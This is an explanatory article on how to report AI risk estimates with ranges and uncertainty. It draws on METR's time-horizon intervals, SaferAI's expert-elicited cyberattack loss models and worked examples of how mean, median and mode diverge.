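# Reporting AI Risk Estimates with Ranges and Uncertainty

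## Kinds of AI risk estimate and the ranges attached to them

An AI risk estimate is a number that describes a possible harm from artificial intelligence, or a development that could lead to harm. It may be a year, a probability, a sum of money or a percentage. Analysts produce estimates so that companies and regulators can compare risks with each other or with a limit they have set in advance. There are still few records of harm from AI, so most estimates rely heavily on judgement, and careful analysts give a range along with the figure.

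Suppose an analyst writes that AI-assisted fraud will cost $1 million a year (an invented figure). Readers cannot tell which years the estimate covers or whether it depends on a condition, such as banks keeping their current fraud checks. "Cost" might mean losses from all fraud in which criminals use AI, or only the uplift, the increase that AI causes over the baseline of fraud that would have happened anyway. The $1 million could be an average over many possible outcomes or the single most likely one. Without a range, readers cannot tell whether the estimate might be off by a tenth or by a factor of ten. They also cannot tell whether it came from a statistical model, one consultant or a survey of fifty people.

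### Four kinds of quantity

Most numbers in AI risk reports are of four kinds. An arrival date is when a capability or event appears, and a trajectory is the path a measured quantity takes leading up to it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a spring 2026 survey in which the median expert expected "artificial general intelligence" in 2050. The survey defined this as commercially available AI that beats strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The date is a conditional estimate that assumes such AI arrives before 2100.

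The median expert put the probability of that event at 80%. Strictly, this is the chance that most of the panel will agree by then that such AI exists. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made a much bolder estimate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

An expected yearly loss is the average damage per year across all possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) gives a template for stating one with a confidence level. In the template, if a model scores above a certain level on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), analysts can be 90% confident that the expected yearly loss will exceed $1 billion.

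A risk share assigns part of a total risk, or of its increase, to one cause. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) splits the effect of AI on cyberattacks into a higher chance that an attack succeeds, a larger number of attacks, and access to richer or better-defended victims. An analyst could use this split to report risk shares, for example that 60% of the added damage comes from the larger number of attacks.

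### Mean, median and mode

The single figure that an analyst gives for a quantity is the central estimate. It can be any of three different things, and for losses they tend to lie far apart. Suppose the fraud analyst believes the following about next year:

| Loss | Chance |
|---|---|
| $0.2 million | 40% |
| $0.5 million | 20% |
| $1 million | 20% |
| $2 million | 15% |
| $6.4 million | 5% |

The mode, the single most likely value, is $0.2 million. The median, which has equal probability on each side, is $0.5 million. The mean, found by multiplying each loss by its probability and adding the results, is $1 million. The analyst could honestly publish any of these, though the largest is five times the smallest. Losses cannot fall below zero but have no obvious ceiling, so rare disasters raise the mean without moving the mode. Here nearly a third of the mean comes from the one-in-twenty case.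 Someone who has to cover the losses year after year needs the mean, while the median is better for judging what next year will probably look like.

AI reports use modes, means and medians, sometimes within one piece of work. Murray and colleagues ask their experts for a mode, but their sample claim is about an expected loss, which is a mean. Forecasters of arrival dates usually, but not always, prefer medians. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticizes several newspapers for comparing the group's old modal year with its new median date, which confuses a switch between statistics with a change in the group's views.

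### Chance variation and epistemic uncertainty

Even an analyst who knew all the odds could not say exactly what fraud will cost next year, because the outcome depends partly on luck. Statisticians call this chance variation, or aleatory uncertainty, and distinguish it from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin that someone flips and immediately covers. The probability of heads is a half both before the flip, when the result is a matter of chance, and afterwards, when it is settled but the observer does not know it.

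The distinction matters in practice because more study can reduce ignorance but not luck. METR, a group that tests AI models, measures a model's ability by its "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. When METR (2026) enlarged its test suite from 170 tasks to 228, the upper bound for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times, because METR had more evidence about the same model.

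Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that uncertainty about advanced AI is largely epistemic, meaning that it comes from missing knowledge. There is little historical data, and outside researchers often lack access to the models. Developers also build these systems by fitting billions of numerical settings to data rather than by assembling parts they understand, so they have no blueprint from which to work out how a system will behave. If this is right, much of the width of AI risk estimates reflects gaps in knowledge that people could at least partly fill, though Touzet and colleagues expect much of the uncertainty to last as long as developers build AI this way.

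The two kinds of uncertainty are easy to confuse when estimating a yearly loss. An attack that happens on average once in twenty years and costs $20 billion has an expected yearly loss of $1 billion, but in nineteen years out of twenty it costs nothing. Being 90% confident that the *expected* damage exceeds $1 billion therefore means being confident about a long-run average, not about the damage in any particular year. Murray and colleagues word their sample claim this way in one place, but elsewhere they refer to the probability that annual damages exceed some sum. Read literally, the second wording also includes the chance variation from year to year, so the two probabilities can differ greatly for rare catastrophes.

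### Three intervals that look alike on a chart

An interval is a lower and an upper figure with a stated chance that the true value lies between them, such as an 80% interval. A chart shows it as a bar with a dot inside. The same bar can represent a calculation from data, one person's belief, or disagreement within a group.

A statistical confidence interval is calculated from data. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR found the bounds by bootstrapping. It repeatedly drew a random sample of tasks from its own suite, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the time horizon each time, then kept the middle 95% of the results. The bounds show how far the estimate might have moved if METR had happened to choose other tasks. The 95% means that if researchers repeated the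 whole study many times, about 95% of the intervals they built this way should contain the true value.

An interval does not include uncertainty about anything the calculation holds fixed. METR compares models with human completion times, but METR (2026) found that only 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. The published intervals do not include this noise or the uncertainty from METR's choice of curve to fit to the results. METR thinks the selection of tasks, which the intervals do cover, matters most, and that reasonable changes to the analysis generally leave the answer inside bounds that are already very wide. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) partly supports this view, finding that the intervals widened by only 14% when the uncertainty in human times was added. But a systematic error that pushes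 all the human times in the same direction could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, and resampling tasks would not reveal it.

Some analysts instead report a Bayesian credible interval, which combines data with starting assumptions and gives the probability that the true value lies within it, provided the assumptions hold. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimates that the time horizon doubles about every 4.3 months, with a 95% credible interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months. Its author warns that this interval is too narrow, again because the calculation treats the human times as known.

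An interval that expresses personal belief does not require a dataset. Murray and colleagues ask each expert for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the truth lies between those two values. They also call the result a confidence interval, and explain that it reflects the expert's epistemic uncertainty rather than chance variation. The quality of such an interval depends on how well the expert judges how much they know.

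The label on a range can change when another writer repeats it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the pace of AI progress at Anthropic at roughly twice its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues describe the range around this estimate, 1.3 to 3 times, as values that would not surprise METR. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, labels the same range "CI", the usual abbreviation for a confidence interval. Readers who see that label will probably assume that the range was calculated and has a 95% chance of containing the true value, but the description by Lifland and colleagues implies neither.

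The spread of answers across experts is another kind of range. Van der Bles and colleagues quote Barack Obama's recollection that, during the search for Osama bin Laden, some intelligence officers put the chance that he was in the suspected compound at 30 or 40%, and others at 80 or 90%. Obama concluded that it was basically 50–50. The range from 30 to 90% measures disagreement among the officers, and no individual officer need have held it as a belief. It would have shrunk to nothing if they had all shared one mistaken assumption. Asking more people does not reliably narrow this kind of range, whereas adding tasks narrowed METR's interval.

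A range from a survey can show either a typical expert's uncertainty or the disagreement among experts, so the wording needs to make clear which is meant. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the experts' median is 2050, with a 25% probability by 2039 and a 75% probability by 2065. As worded, those dates describe a typical expert's uncertainty, not how much the experts disagreed.

### The framework of van der Bles and colleagues

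Van der Bles and colleagues begin by distinguishing uncertainty about facts, numbers and science. A fact might be whether criminals used AI in a particular fraud, and a number might be last year's losses. A scientific question might be whether success on test tasks predicts success in crime. They illustrate all three kinds with a coin. Whether it shows heads is a fact. The probability of one half is a number, and it can be wrong, because a US penny spun on its edge reportedly lands heads only about 20% of the time. If the coin's owner is a trickster, it may have two heads, in which case the model of a fair coin fails and a narrow interval around one half is worthless.

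They devised the framework mainly for uncertainty about the past and present, whereas most AI risk estimates concern the future and so include some chance variation. But they note that forecasts usually contain a strong epistemic element, and they apply the framework to climate change, so extending it to AI risk seems a modest step.

Their other main distinction is between direct and indirect uncertainty. Direct uncertainty is about the fact, number or hypothesis itself, and an interval can express it. Indirect uncertainty is about the quality of the supporting evidence. Medical reviewers often report both, giving an interval for a treatment's effect and a separate grade for the studies behind it. METR publishes intervals on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and in May 2026 it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.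 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describe those capabilities as getting harder to measure. METR's assessment of Anthropic carries a more serious caveat, which the range of 1.3 to 3 times does not reflect. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence allowed several interpretations.

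Analysts can sometimes turn indirect uncertainty into direct uncertainty. Van der Bles and colleagues describe medical researchers who asked experts how much the flaws in weaker studies might have biased the results, and then widened the intervals to match. ErnestScribbler did something similar with the human completion times. This method works only when someone is willing to estimate the size of the doubt.

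Readers can confuse the size of a risk with the strength of the evidence for it when one label covers both. The International Agency for Research on Cancer puts processed meat and cigarettes in the same category, "carcinogenic to humans", because it judges the evidence linking each to cancer to be equally strong. Many people took this to mean that they are equally dangerous, which does not follow.

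Van der Bles and colleagues list nine forms for expressing direct uncertainty, from most to least precise. The middle column below draws on their examples, and the last column applies each form to the invented fraud estimate.

| Form of expression | Real example | The fraud estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Full probability distribution | Graphs of how common hepatitis C may be in England | The table of five losses and their chances |
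| 2. Summary of a distribution | 601,027 violent deaths in the Iraq war, 95% interval 426,369 to 793,663 (one contested survey) | Median $0.5 million, 95% interval $0.2 million to $2 million |
| 3. Rounded figure, range or order of magnitude | 1,945 to 2,491 tigers in India | Between $0.2 million and $2 million |
| 4. Predefined category | Sea-level rise has "likely" sped up, where "likely" means 66–100% | "Unlikely" to reach $2 million, where "unlikely" means under 33% |
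| 5. Qualifying words | The dodo "probably" weighed 10.5 to 17.5 kg | Roughly $1 million |
| 6. List of possibilities | An asteroid or volcanoes killed the dinosaurs | A few hundred thousand dollars, or several million |
| 7. Mention that uncertainty exists | A DNA expert "unable to quantify" the support for a match | The true loss may be different |
| 8. No mention of uncertainty | 1.44 million unemployed people in the UK | $1 million a year |
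| 9. Explicit denial | Dick Cheney in 2002: "no doubt" that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction | The loss will certainly be $1 million |

The order reflects how much detail each form can convey, not how good the estimate is. An analyst can draw a full distribution from a bad model, and experiments are needed to find out whether readers trust the more precise forms. The original claim about fraud is at step 8.

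Readers can miss an interval even when it is published. The newsletter Understanding AI noted that METR's time-horizon chart put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but readers had to hover over the dot to see the interval of 5 to 66 hours.

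## How a risk model turns expert judgements into a range

METR could calculate its intervals from test results. Nobody has comparable data on the yearly damage from AI-assisted hacking, so analysts have to build a range from people's judgements. In December 2025 the nonprofit SaferAI published one of the first systematic attempts, covering nine kinds of cyberattack. Murray and colleagues set out the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* gives the results.

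SaferAI estimates the expected yearly loss from each kind of attack by multiplying four factors that are easier to estimate separately: the number of attacker groups, the number of attempts each group makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. Each factor has its own range, and the width of the final range depends largely on how the analyst combines the four ranges.

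### From scenarios to a baseline

The first step is to choose scenarios. Murray and colleagues combined the possible attackers, targets and types of attack into 560 candidates, far too many to model. SaferAI kept nine, ranging from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by a leading state's hackers. It favoured common, realistic attacks and dropped any in which it expected AI to make little difference.

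In the second step, SaferAI breaks each scenario into factors and models the chance of success in the most detail. It divides an attack into stages, such as getting into a network and taking data out of it, and the attack fails if any stage fails. Each stage's probability assumes that the previous stage succeeded, so the probabilities multiply. Nine stages that each succeed 80% of the time give an overall chance of 13%. If AI raised each stage to 85%, the overall chance would be 23%, so modest help at every stage can increase the number of successful attacks by more than 70%.

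The third step is to estimate the baseline, the loss to expect if attackers got no real help from AI. In one scenario, groups of about ten people attack companies with 75 to 250 employees using ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. SaferAI assumed ten such groups, each making 200 attempts a year, with a 6.4% chance of success and damage of about $0.8 million per success. Multiplying these best estimates, without running a simulation, gives a baseline of $102 million a year.

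The model's inputs are uncertain because criminals do not publish their failure rates and victims often keep attacks quiet. Two security firms' figures for the average ransom differed by a factor of about four. As a rough check, SaferAI scaled up the ransom income in its model to all similar criminals and got about $600 million a year, not far from an outside estimate of $813 million for worldwide ransom payments in 2024. But the check covers only ransoms, and about four-fifths of the damage in the model is the cost of recovering from an attack.

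Murray and colleagues also tested whether an expert reviewer would notice bad inputs. They replaced three of the twelve probabilities in a scenario with false ones and gave false reasons for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. This is limited evidence, because they tested only one reviewer and had warned him that some values might be false. At one stage of the scenario, the original estimate was 50%, with a range of 20 to 90%, and the false one was 85%. The reviewer thought the false figures "probably a little high" and suggested 60%, with a range of 40 to 80%. He was right that the false estimate was too high, but his range was little more than half as wide as the original.

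### What the experts had to estimate

The fourth step links the model to measures of AI capability. SaferAI chose two benchmarks and ranked the tasks in each by difficulty. Cybench consists of exercises from hacking competitions, and BountyBench consists of real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. In the fifth step, experts imagine an AI system that can reliably solve a particular task but none harder, and estimate each factor for attackers with unrestricted use of that system.

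This link adds uncertainty that the final range leaves out, because real AI systems do not solve tasks strictly in order of difficulty. The best system for which SaferAI had BountyBench results solved five of the 47 ranked tasks, at positions 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. SaferAI added up these positions to get 113, then found the longest run of tasks, starting from the easiest, whose positions add up to no more than 113. That run is the first 14 tasks, and the rest of the calculation treats the system as able to do those tasks and nothing harder.

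SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each had to estimate ten factors at five levels of AI ability and give reasons for each of the 50 sets of figures. They answered alone, discussed their disagreements in an online workshop led by people with strong forecasting records, and then answered again alone. They did not have to agree. In one dispute, some experts thought AI would bring in new ransomware groups, while others argued that the main obstacle for newcomers is a lack of criminal contacts and reputation, which AI cannot supply.

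An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's would normally have reason to give a wide range. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* tests this by calculating, for each expert, the correlation between the width of their ranges and their distance from the group average. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38. A low correlation does not prove overconfidence, since an expert who disagrees with the group may know more. But some answers did appear to be mistakes. One expert gave a figure only a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline, and another gave the same answer at every level of AI ability.

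One scenario takes each expert up to a month of part-time work, so SaferAI used human experts only for the ransomware scenario. For the other eight, it had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five professionals, such as a malware analyst and a specialist in network defence. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values. The ranges for these eight scenarios therefore depend on how much one language model's answers differ across the five roles.

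### From three figures to a distribution

The sixth step turns all these answers into one range. SaferAI first fits a curve to each expert's best guess, two bounds and level of confidence, so that a computer can draw random values from the curve.

For probabilities it uses the beta distribution, a family of curves that stay between 0 and 100%. Two settings control the shape. Suppose an expert thinks a stage has a 60% chance of success and is 80% confident that the true figure is between 40% and 76%. If the analyst puts half of the remaining 20% below 40% and half above 76%, a beta distribution with settings 7 and 5 fits almost exactly. It peaks at 60%, but its mean is slightly lower, at 58%, because the curve stretches further to the left.

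SaferAI uses the PERT distribution for numbers of attackers and sums of money, which have no natural ceiling. This is a beta curve stretched between a minimum *a* and a maximum *b*, with its peak at the expert's best guess *m* and a mean of (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6. The computer searches for values of *a* and *b* that put the right share of probability between the expert's lowest and highest plausible values, so the curve extends somewhat beyond them. Even so, no simulated attack can cost more than *b*. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably understates the total risk when rare disasters account for much of the harm, and recommend modelling such disasters separately.

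The computer then runs a Monte Carlo simulation. In each run it draws one value for every factor and multiplies them to get a yearly loss. After 100,000 runs it sorts the results, and the range from the 5,000th lowest to the 5,000th highest is a 90% interval. The draws leave out chance variation, so this is an interval for the expected yearly loss.

In each run, the computer picks one expert at random and takes every value from that expert's curves. Suppose there are two experts, each certain of their figures. One expects 200 attacks a year with a 2% chance of success, or four successful attacks a year. The other expects 50 attacks a year with a 0.5% chance, or 0.25 successful attacks a year. If the computer uses one expert per run, half the runs give four and half give 0.25. If it picked an expert separately for each value, half the runs would combine one expert's number of attacks with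 the other's chance of success and give one successful attack a year, which neither expert believes. The range would be too narrow because mixing would lose the link between expecting more attacks and expecting a higher chance of success.

The result combines each expert's own uncertainty with the disagreement between experts. All experts count equally, so an expert who misread a question still supplies its answer in one run out of nine.

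### Multiplying three ranges by hand

A smaller example shows what the simulation does. Suppose an analyst has these invented figures for one kind of AI-assisted attack:

| Factor | Median | 90% interval | Upper end ÷ median | Logarithm (base 10) | Logarithm squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks a year | 100 | 25 to 400 | 4 | 0.602 | 0.362 |
| Chance of success | 1% | 0.2% to 5% | 5 | 0.699 | 0.489 |
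| Damage per success | $1 million | $0.1 million to $10 million | 10 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The analyst thinks each factor could be off by some multiple, and that the number of attacks is as likely to be four times the median as a quarter of it. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve, expresses this kind of belief. The median loss is the product of the three medians: 100 × 1% × $1 million, or $1 million a year.

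Multiplying quantities means adding their logarithms, and when independent uncertainties are added, the squares of their widths add up. The squares in the last column sum to 1.851. The square root of this is 1.361, and 10 to the power 1.361 is about 23. The 90% interval therefore runs from a twenty-third of the median to 23 times the median, or from about $44,000 to $23 million.

Multiplying the three low ends together, and then the three high ends, gives a range much too wide to call a 90% interval if the factors are independent. That range runs from $5,000 (25 × 0.2% × $0.1 million) to $200 million (400 × 5% × $10 million) and would contain the true figure about 99.5% of the time. For the loss to reach $200 million in this calculation, all three factors would have to be at their upper ends at once, but when factors are independent, a high value for one will often be combined with a middling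 or low value for another. The range would be a correct 90% interval only if the factors moved together perfectly.

SaferAI's published figures show the same effect. For the ransomware scenario with the best AI of late 2025, the language model's answers give 90% intervals for the number of groups, the attempts per group, the chance of success and the cost of recovery. Multiplying the four low ends gives recovery costs of about $0.3 million a year, and multiplying the four high ends gives about $9.5 billion. The simulation's 90% interval is narrower, from $6 million to $1.4 billion.

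The hand calculation also shows where more research would help most. In the example, damage per success accounts for over half of the sum of squares. If the analyst knew the damage per success exactly, the interval would shrink to between $120,000 and $8.4 million. If the analyst instead knew the number of attacks exactly, the interval would be $60,000 to $17 million. SaferAI looked for a similarly dominant factor in its nine models but found that all four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty.

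### When factors move together

Real factors usually fall between independence and perfect agreement. If each pair of logarithms in the example had a correlation of 0.5, the median loss would still be $1 million, but the 90% interval would run from about $13,000 to $78 million. With the same expert answers, the upper end is more than three times as high as it is under independence.

Factors can be linked because of how an expert thinks or because of how the world works. An expert who overrates AI will probably overrate its effect on every factor, and drawing all the values in a run from one person preserves this link. SaferAI also asks about all the factors at the same level of AI ability, which captures some of what the stages of an attack have in common. But the models have no causal links between the four main factors. For example, Murray and colleagues say that more criminals would probably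 attack if success became more likely, but the number of attackers in their models does not change with the chance of success.

They could add such links with copulas, mathematical functions that join separate distributions with a chosen strength of dependence. SaferAI has not done so because experts, who already have to provide 50 sets of figures, would also have to estimate the strength of each link. That is understandable, but leaving out a link amounts to assuming that its strength is zero. Links can also narrow the range. If companies improve their defences when attacks become common, a high number of attacks goes with a low chance of success. With a correlation of −0.5 between those two factors alone, the interval in the example narrows to between $64,000 and $16 million.

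### What the nine models produced

With the best AI of late 2025, the expected loss was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. This count is less striking because SaferAI had already excluded scenarios in which it expected AI to make little difference. Amateur invoice fraud had the largest proportional increase, because the language model rated AI as already good at writing personal emails and researching victims. Expected losses were higher still for a hypothetical AI system able to solve the hardest tasks SaferAI had selected from both benchmarks.

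In the other two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by a leading state, the expected loss fell. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* gives two reasons. First, the language model's estimates allowed for the possibility that AI tools of the time might mislead or slow down skilled attackers. Second, its ranges tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which lowers the mean even if the best guess does not fall. For example, an invented baseline with a minimum of $0.1 million, a best guess of $1 million and a maximum of $10 million has a mean of $2.35 million by the PERT formula. If an estimator raises the best guess to $1.2 million but narrows the limits to $0.5 million and $2.5 million, the mean falls by nearly half, to $1.3 million.

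In SaferAI's charts, each bar shows the increase in one scenario, calculated as the mean loss with AI divided by the mean baseline loss. The line through each bar is an interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the loss distribution with AI. Readers used to 90% or 95% intervals could easily assume the lines cover much more of the distribution than they do. In the three-factor example, the interquartile range is about $277,000 to $3.6 million, while the 90% interval is $44,000 to $23 million. The lines also leave out the considerable uncertainty about the baseline, because SaferAI divides by a single mean figure.

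For the ransomware scenario, SaferAI could compare human experts' estimates with the language model's. The experts expected much larger increases, sometimes more than ten times as large. Their mean was above the top of their interquartile range, which happens when a few very high values pull the average up. The mean in the three-factor example, about $6 million, is also above its interquartile range. The language model's probability estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. The gap in expected increases came from quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, for which the language model's estimates were up to 70% lower.

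The language model's answers also varied less from role to role than the experts' answers varied from person to person. Five roles played by one model are likely to overlook the same things, so the smaller variation may not reflect real agreement. The model also sometimes gave inconsistent answers, predicting less risk from an AI system that could solve a harder task even though SaferAI had told it that such a system could solve all the easier tasks too. The comparison cannot show whether the model or the experts were closer to the true values, because nobody knows those values. It suggests, however, that the other eight scenarios would have had higher losses and wider ranges if people had estimated them.

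The language model's results for total yearly losses in the ransomware scenario were:

| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Mode | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best AI of late 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| AI that solves the hardest selected tasks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The mode of $103 million is almost the same as the baseline of $102 million, but this doesn't show that AI adds nothing, because the two are different statistics. The baseline is a product of best estimates, while the mode is the peak of a simulated, very lopsided distribution. SaferAI measures the increase by comparing means.

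SaferAI reports that the ranges widen in almost every scenario as AI becomes more capable. Here the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles grows by about two-thirds in dollars, but the ratio between them falls from about 200 for the AI of late 2025 to 96 for the more capable system. The human experts' distributions had longer tails at each higher level of AI ability, even relative to the width of their middle half. This seems more sensible, because the experts knew something about existing AI but had to guess about systems that did not yet exist. The language model's distributions showed no such pattern.

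### Whether to ask for the total directly

In a 2026 exchange with SaferAI's researchers, AI safety researcher Fabien Roger objected to fixing the formula in advance and using experts only to fill in the numbers. He guessed that experts would estimate the yearly damage better if someone described the AI system to them and asked for the total. They could then use everything they knew about the system, including things that two benchmark scores do not capture. He still wanted experts to explain their answers, with small models of their own if they liked, so that others could check the reasoning.

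The researchers replied that experts had told them narrow questions were easier to think about and easier for a group to agree on. They also cited a standard textbook on expert judgement, which draws on studies from 1988, 1994 and 1996 to conclude that breaking a question down improves the answers. They admitted that those studies were old and might not apply to models like theirs, and that multiplying the answers might undo whatever they gained from better ones.

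Roger thought ease of agreement was a bad reason to ask experts narrow questions. If experts agree on every narrow question and still disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the pieces fit together. A model that uses only their narrow answers combines them with the organizer's own formula, which most of the experts might reject, so the resulting range leaves out their disagreement. SaferAI's researchers answered that experts may give different totals because they are picturing different attacks, and that narrow questions ensure that everyone pictures the same one. They conceded that picturing different attacks might be useful, since averaging over them could cover more of what might happen, but they had not tested this.

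Murray and colleagues describe much the same trade-off. An expert who estimates a broad outcome can implicitly allow for routes that no model lists, while a detailed model will always miss some. Experts answering narrow questions may also each imagine a different method of attack, so their combined answers may not describe any attack that could really happen. But a detailed model, unlike a single figure for the total increase in risk, can show which stage of an attack AI helps with most. SaferAI uses it to divide that increase among the factors.

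Roger's most serious criticism concerns what the formula leaves out. SaferAI's models keep defences fixed while attackers get better AI, on the grounds that attackers will probably adopt it sooner. Roger pointed out that the number of attacks could rise sharply if they became very profitable, and that companies losing a lot of money would spend more on security. Governments might step in, defenders could use AI to find and fix their own flaws first, and new kinds of attack might appear. He argued that any of these could change the total more than the details of the narrow estimates. The researchers agreed that the models' biggest weakness was probably that they are static, but doubted that experts would account for such reactions any better if asked to estimate the total.

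Asking people directly for an overall estimate is practical. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, asked a small number of respondents about total yearly damage from worms, which are programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves. They answered with and without assuming that a particular AI capability was widely available. Under that assumption, the median estimate of expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars, and the median probability of at least one worm attack causing $10 billion or more of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Such answers can account for how criminals and companies would react, but readers cannot see how much each respondent allowed for those reactions.

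Neither side has evidence that its method predicts AI-related losses better. Roger's argument is stronger for the total, because an interval built from narrow answers reflects uncertainty about the inputs but not about the formula. The detailed model is clearly better for deciding which stage of an attack to defend. SaferAI's researchers said they would like to do both and use the direct estimates to find where the detailed models are unrealistic, but they had not yet had the time or the money to pay enough experts.

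### Checking the ranges against events

SaferAI has compared its language model's estimates with those of human experts, but agreement between two sets of guesses cannot show that either is right. In 2026 it said it still had not compared the estimates with records of real attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* warns readers not to treat the results as forecasts or base decisions on the exact numbers.

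Some of the predictions are testable. Murray and colleagues report that one model predicts each criminal group will carry out substantially more ransomware attacks of a certain type once AI can solve all of BountyBench, an increase large enough for security firms to notice. The cause would be hard to trace, since AI systems and criminal habits are both changing quickly. Murray and colleagues consider controlled experiments a cleaner test. Researchers would measure how well people do a task with and without AI, and SaferAI would publish its predictions beforehand.

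Experiments of this kind would also help test whether the ranges are the right width, which is hard to do with total losses. Good 90% intervals should miss the truth about one time in ten, so it takes dozens of them to tell whether an analyst's ranges are too narrow. Nine yearly totals are too few, and they are also hard to measure because each is a long-run average that can only be roughly estimated from one year's losses. There are many more individual factors, so testing those would give many more intervals to check.

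## What a single number leaves out of a forecast

Headlines and summaries usually reduce a forecast to one figure. Forecasts of losses, catastrophes and arrival dates tend to be lopsided, so the figure depends heavily on which central estimate the writer picks.

### How far the mean of a loss can be from the median

In the three-factor example, the median loss is $1 million a year and the 90% interval runs from $44,000 to $23 million. The loss follows a lognormal distribution, and one number, σ (sigma), describes its spread. It is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the loss. A 90% interval on a bell curve reaches 1.645 standard deviations to each side of the middle. Here the interval reaches a factor of 23 to each side, and the natural logarithm of 23 is about 3.13, so σ is 3.13 ÷ 1.645, or about 1.9. The mode and the mean follow from σ and the median, where exp(*x*) is the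 number 2.718 raised to the power *x*:

| Central estimate | Formula | Value | Chance that the loss is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | median × exp(−σ²) | $27,000 | 97% |
| Median | | $1 million | 50% |
| Mean | median × exp(σ²/2) | $6.1 million | 17% |

The mean is so high because the distribution is symmetrical in multiples of the median, not in dollars. A loss of 23 times the median is as likely as a loss of a twenty-third of it, but the first is $22 million above the median and the second is less than $1 million below it. The worst 5% of outcomes account for about 60% of the mean. An analyst who leaves them out may still get the median right but will badly underestimate what the attacks cost in the long run.

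In the formula, greater uncertainty also raises the mean. If the analyst knew that each successful attack cost exactly $1 million, σ would fall to about 1.3 and the mean to $2.3 million, while the median stayed at $1 million. Overconfident experts therefore make expected losses look too small even when their best guesses are sound.

The mode is the least informative of the three here. It lies below the 90% interval, and it depends on the scale of the chart's axis. On an axis where each step multiplies the loss by ten, the same distribution peaks at $1 million.

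### Why the mean is the probability of a one-off event

Fraud losses recur every year, so their long-run average has an obvious meaning. The mean is easier to dismiss for a global catastrophe, which would happen at most once. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk of some catastrophe is 10%, and a 90% chance that it is only 0.1%. The median risk is 0.1%, which the analyst considers nine times as likely as 10%.

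The probability to act on is still the mean, 1.09%. If 1,000 planets were in the analyst's position, 100 would face a 10% risk, and about ten of those would suffer the catastrophe. The other 900 would face a 0.1% risk, and about one of them would suffer it. The expected total is 10.9 in 1,000. An insurer who used the median, 0.1%, would charge $1 million for $1 billion of cover and pay out $10.9 million on average.

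The mean and median of an uncertain loss are useful for different purposes, but a single event that either happens or doesn't has only one probability, which already accounts for the analyst's doubts about the risk.

### An estimate of 1.6% for AI catastrophe

In 2022 the Future Fund, a charitable fund, ran an essay contest inviting challenges to its views on AI. The fund put the chance that human-level AI would lead to catastrophe at 15%, and gave 3% as an example of a figure low enough to change its plans. A health economist who entered the contest estimated the risk from AI escaping human control at 1.6%, and argued that means are misleading when uncertainty about a risk spans several orders of magnitude.

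The method came from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord. The paradox is that plausible estimates imply many alien civilizations, yet nobody has seen any. These estimates multiply several factors, such as the number of habitable planets per star. Sandberg and colleagues drew each factor at random from the published estimates instead of using one best guess. The mean number of civilizations can then be very high even when there is a good chance that none exist. If a coin toss decided between ten billion civilizations and zero, the mean would be five billion, but finding none would not be surprising.

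The economist applied this to the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's six-step chain to catastrophe. Forty-two volunteers from online forums gave a probability for each step, assuming the earlier steps had happened. A computer then picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3%, and about one in twenty was 50% or more. The ordinary mean of the products was 9.65%. The 1.6% approximates a different average, the geometric mean of the odds. Calculating that average exactly requires converting each probability to odds, averaging the logarithms of the odds, and converting the result back to a probability.

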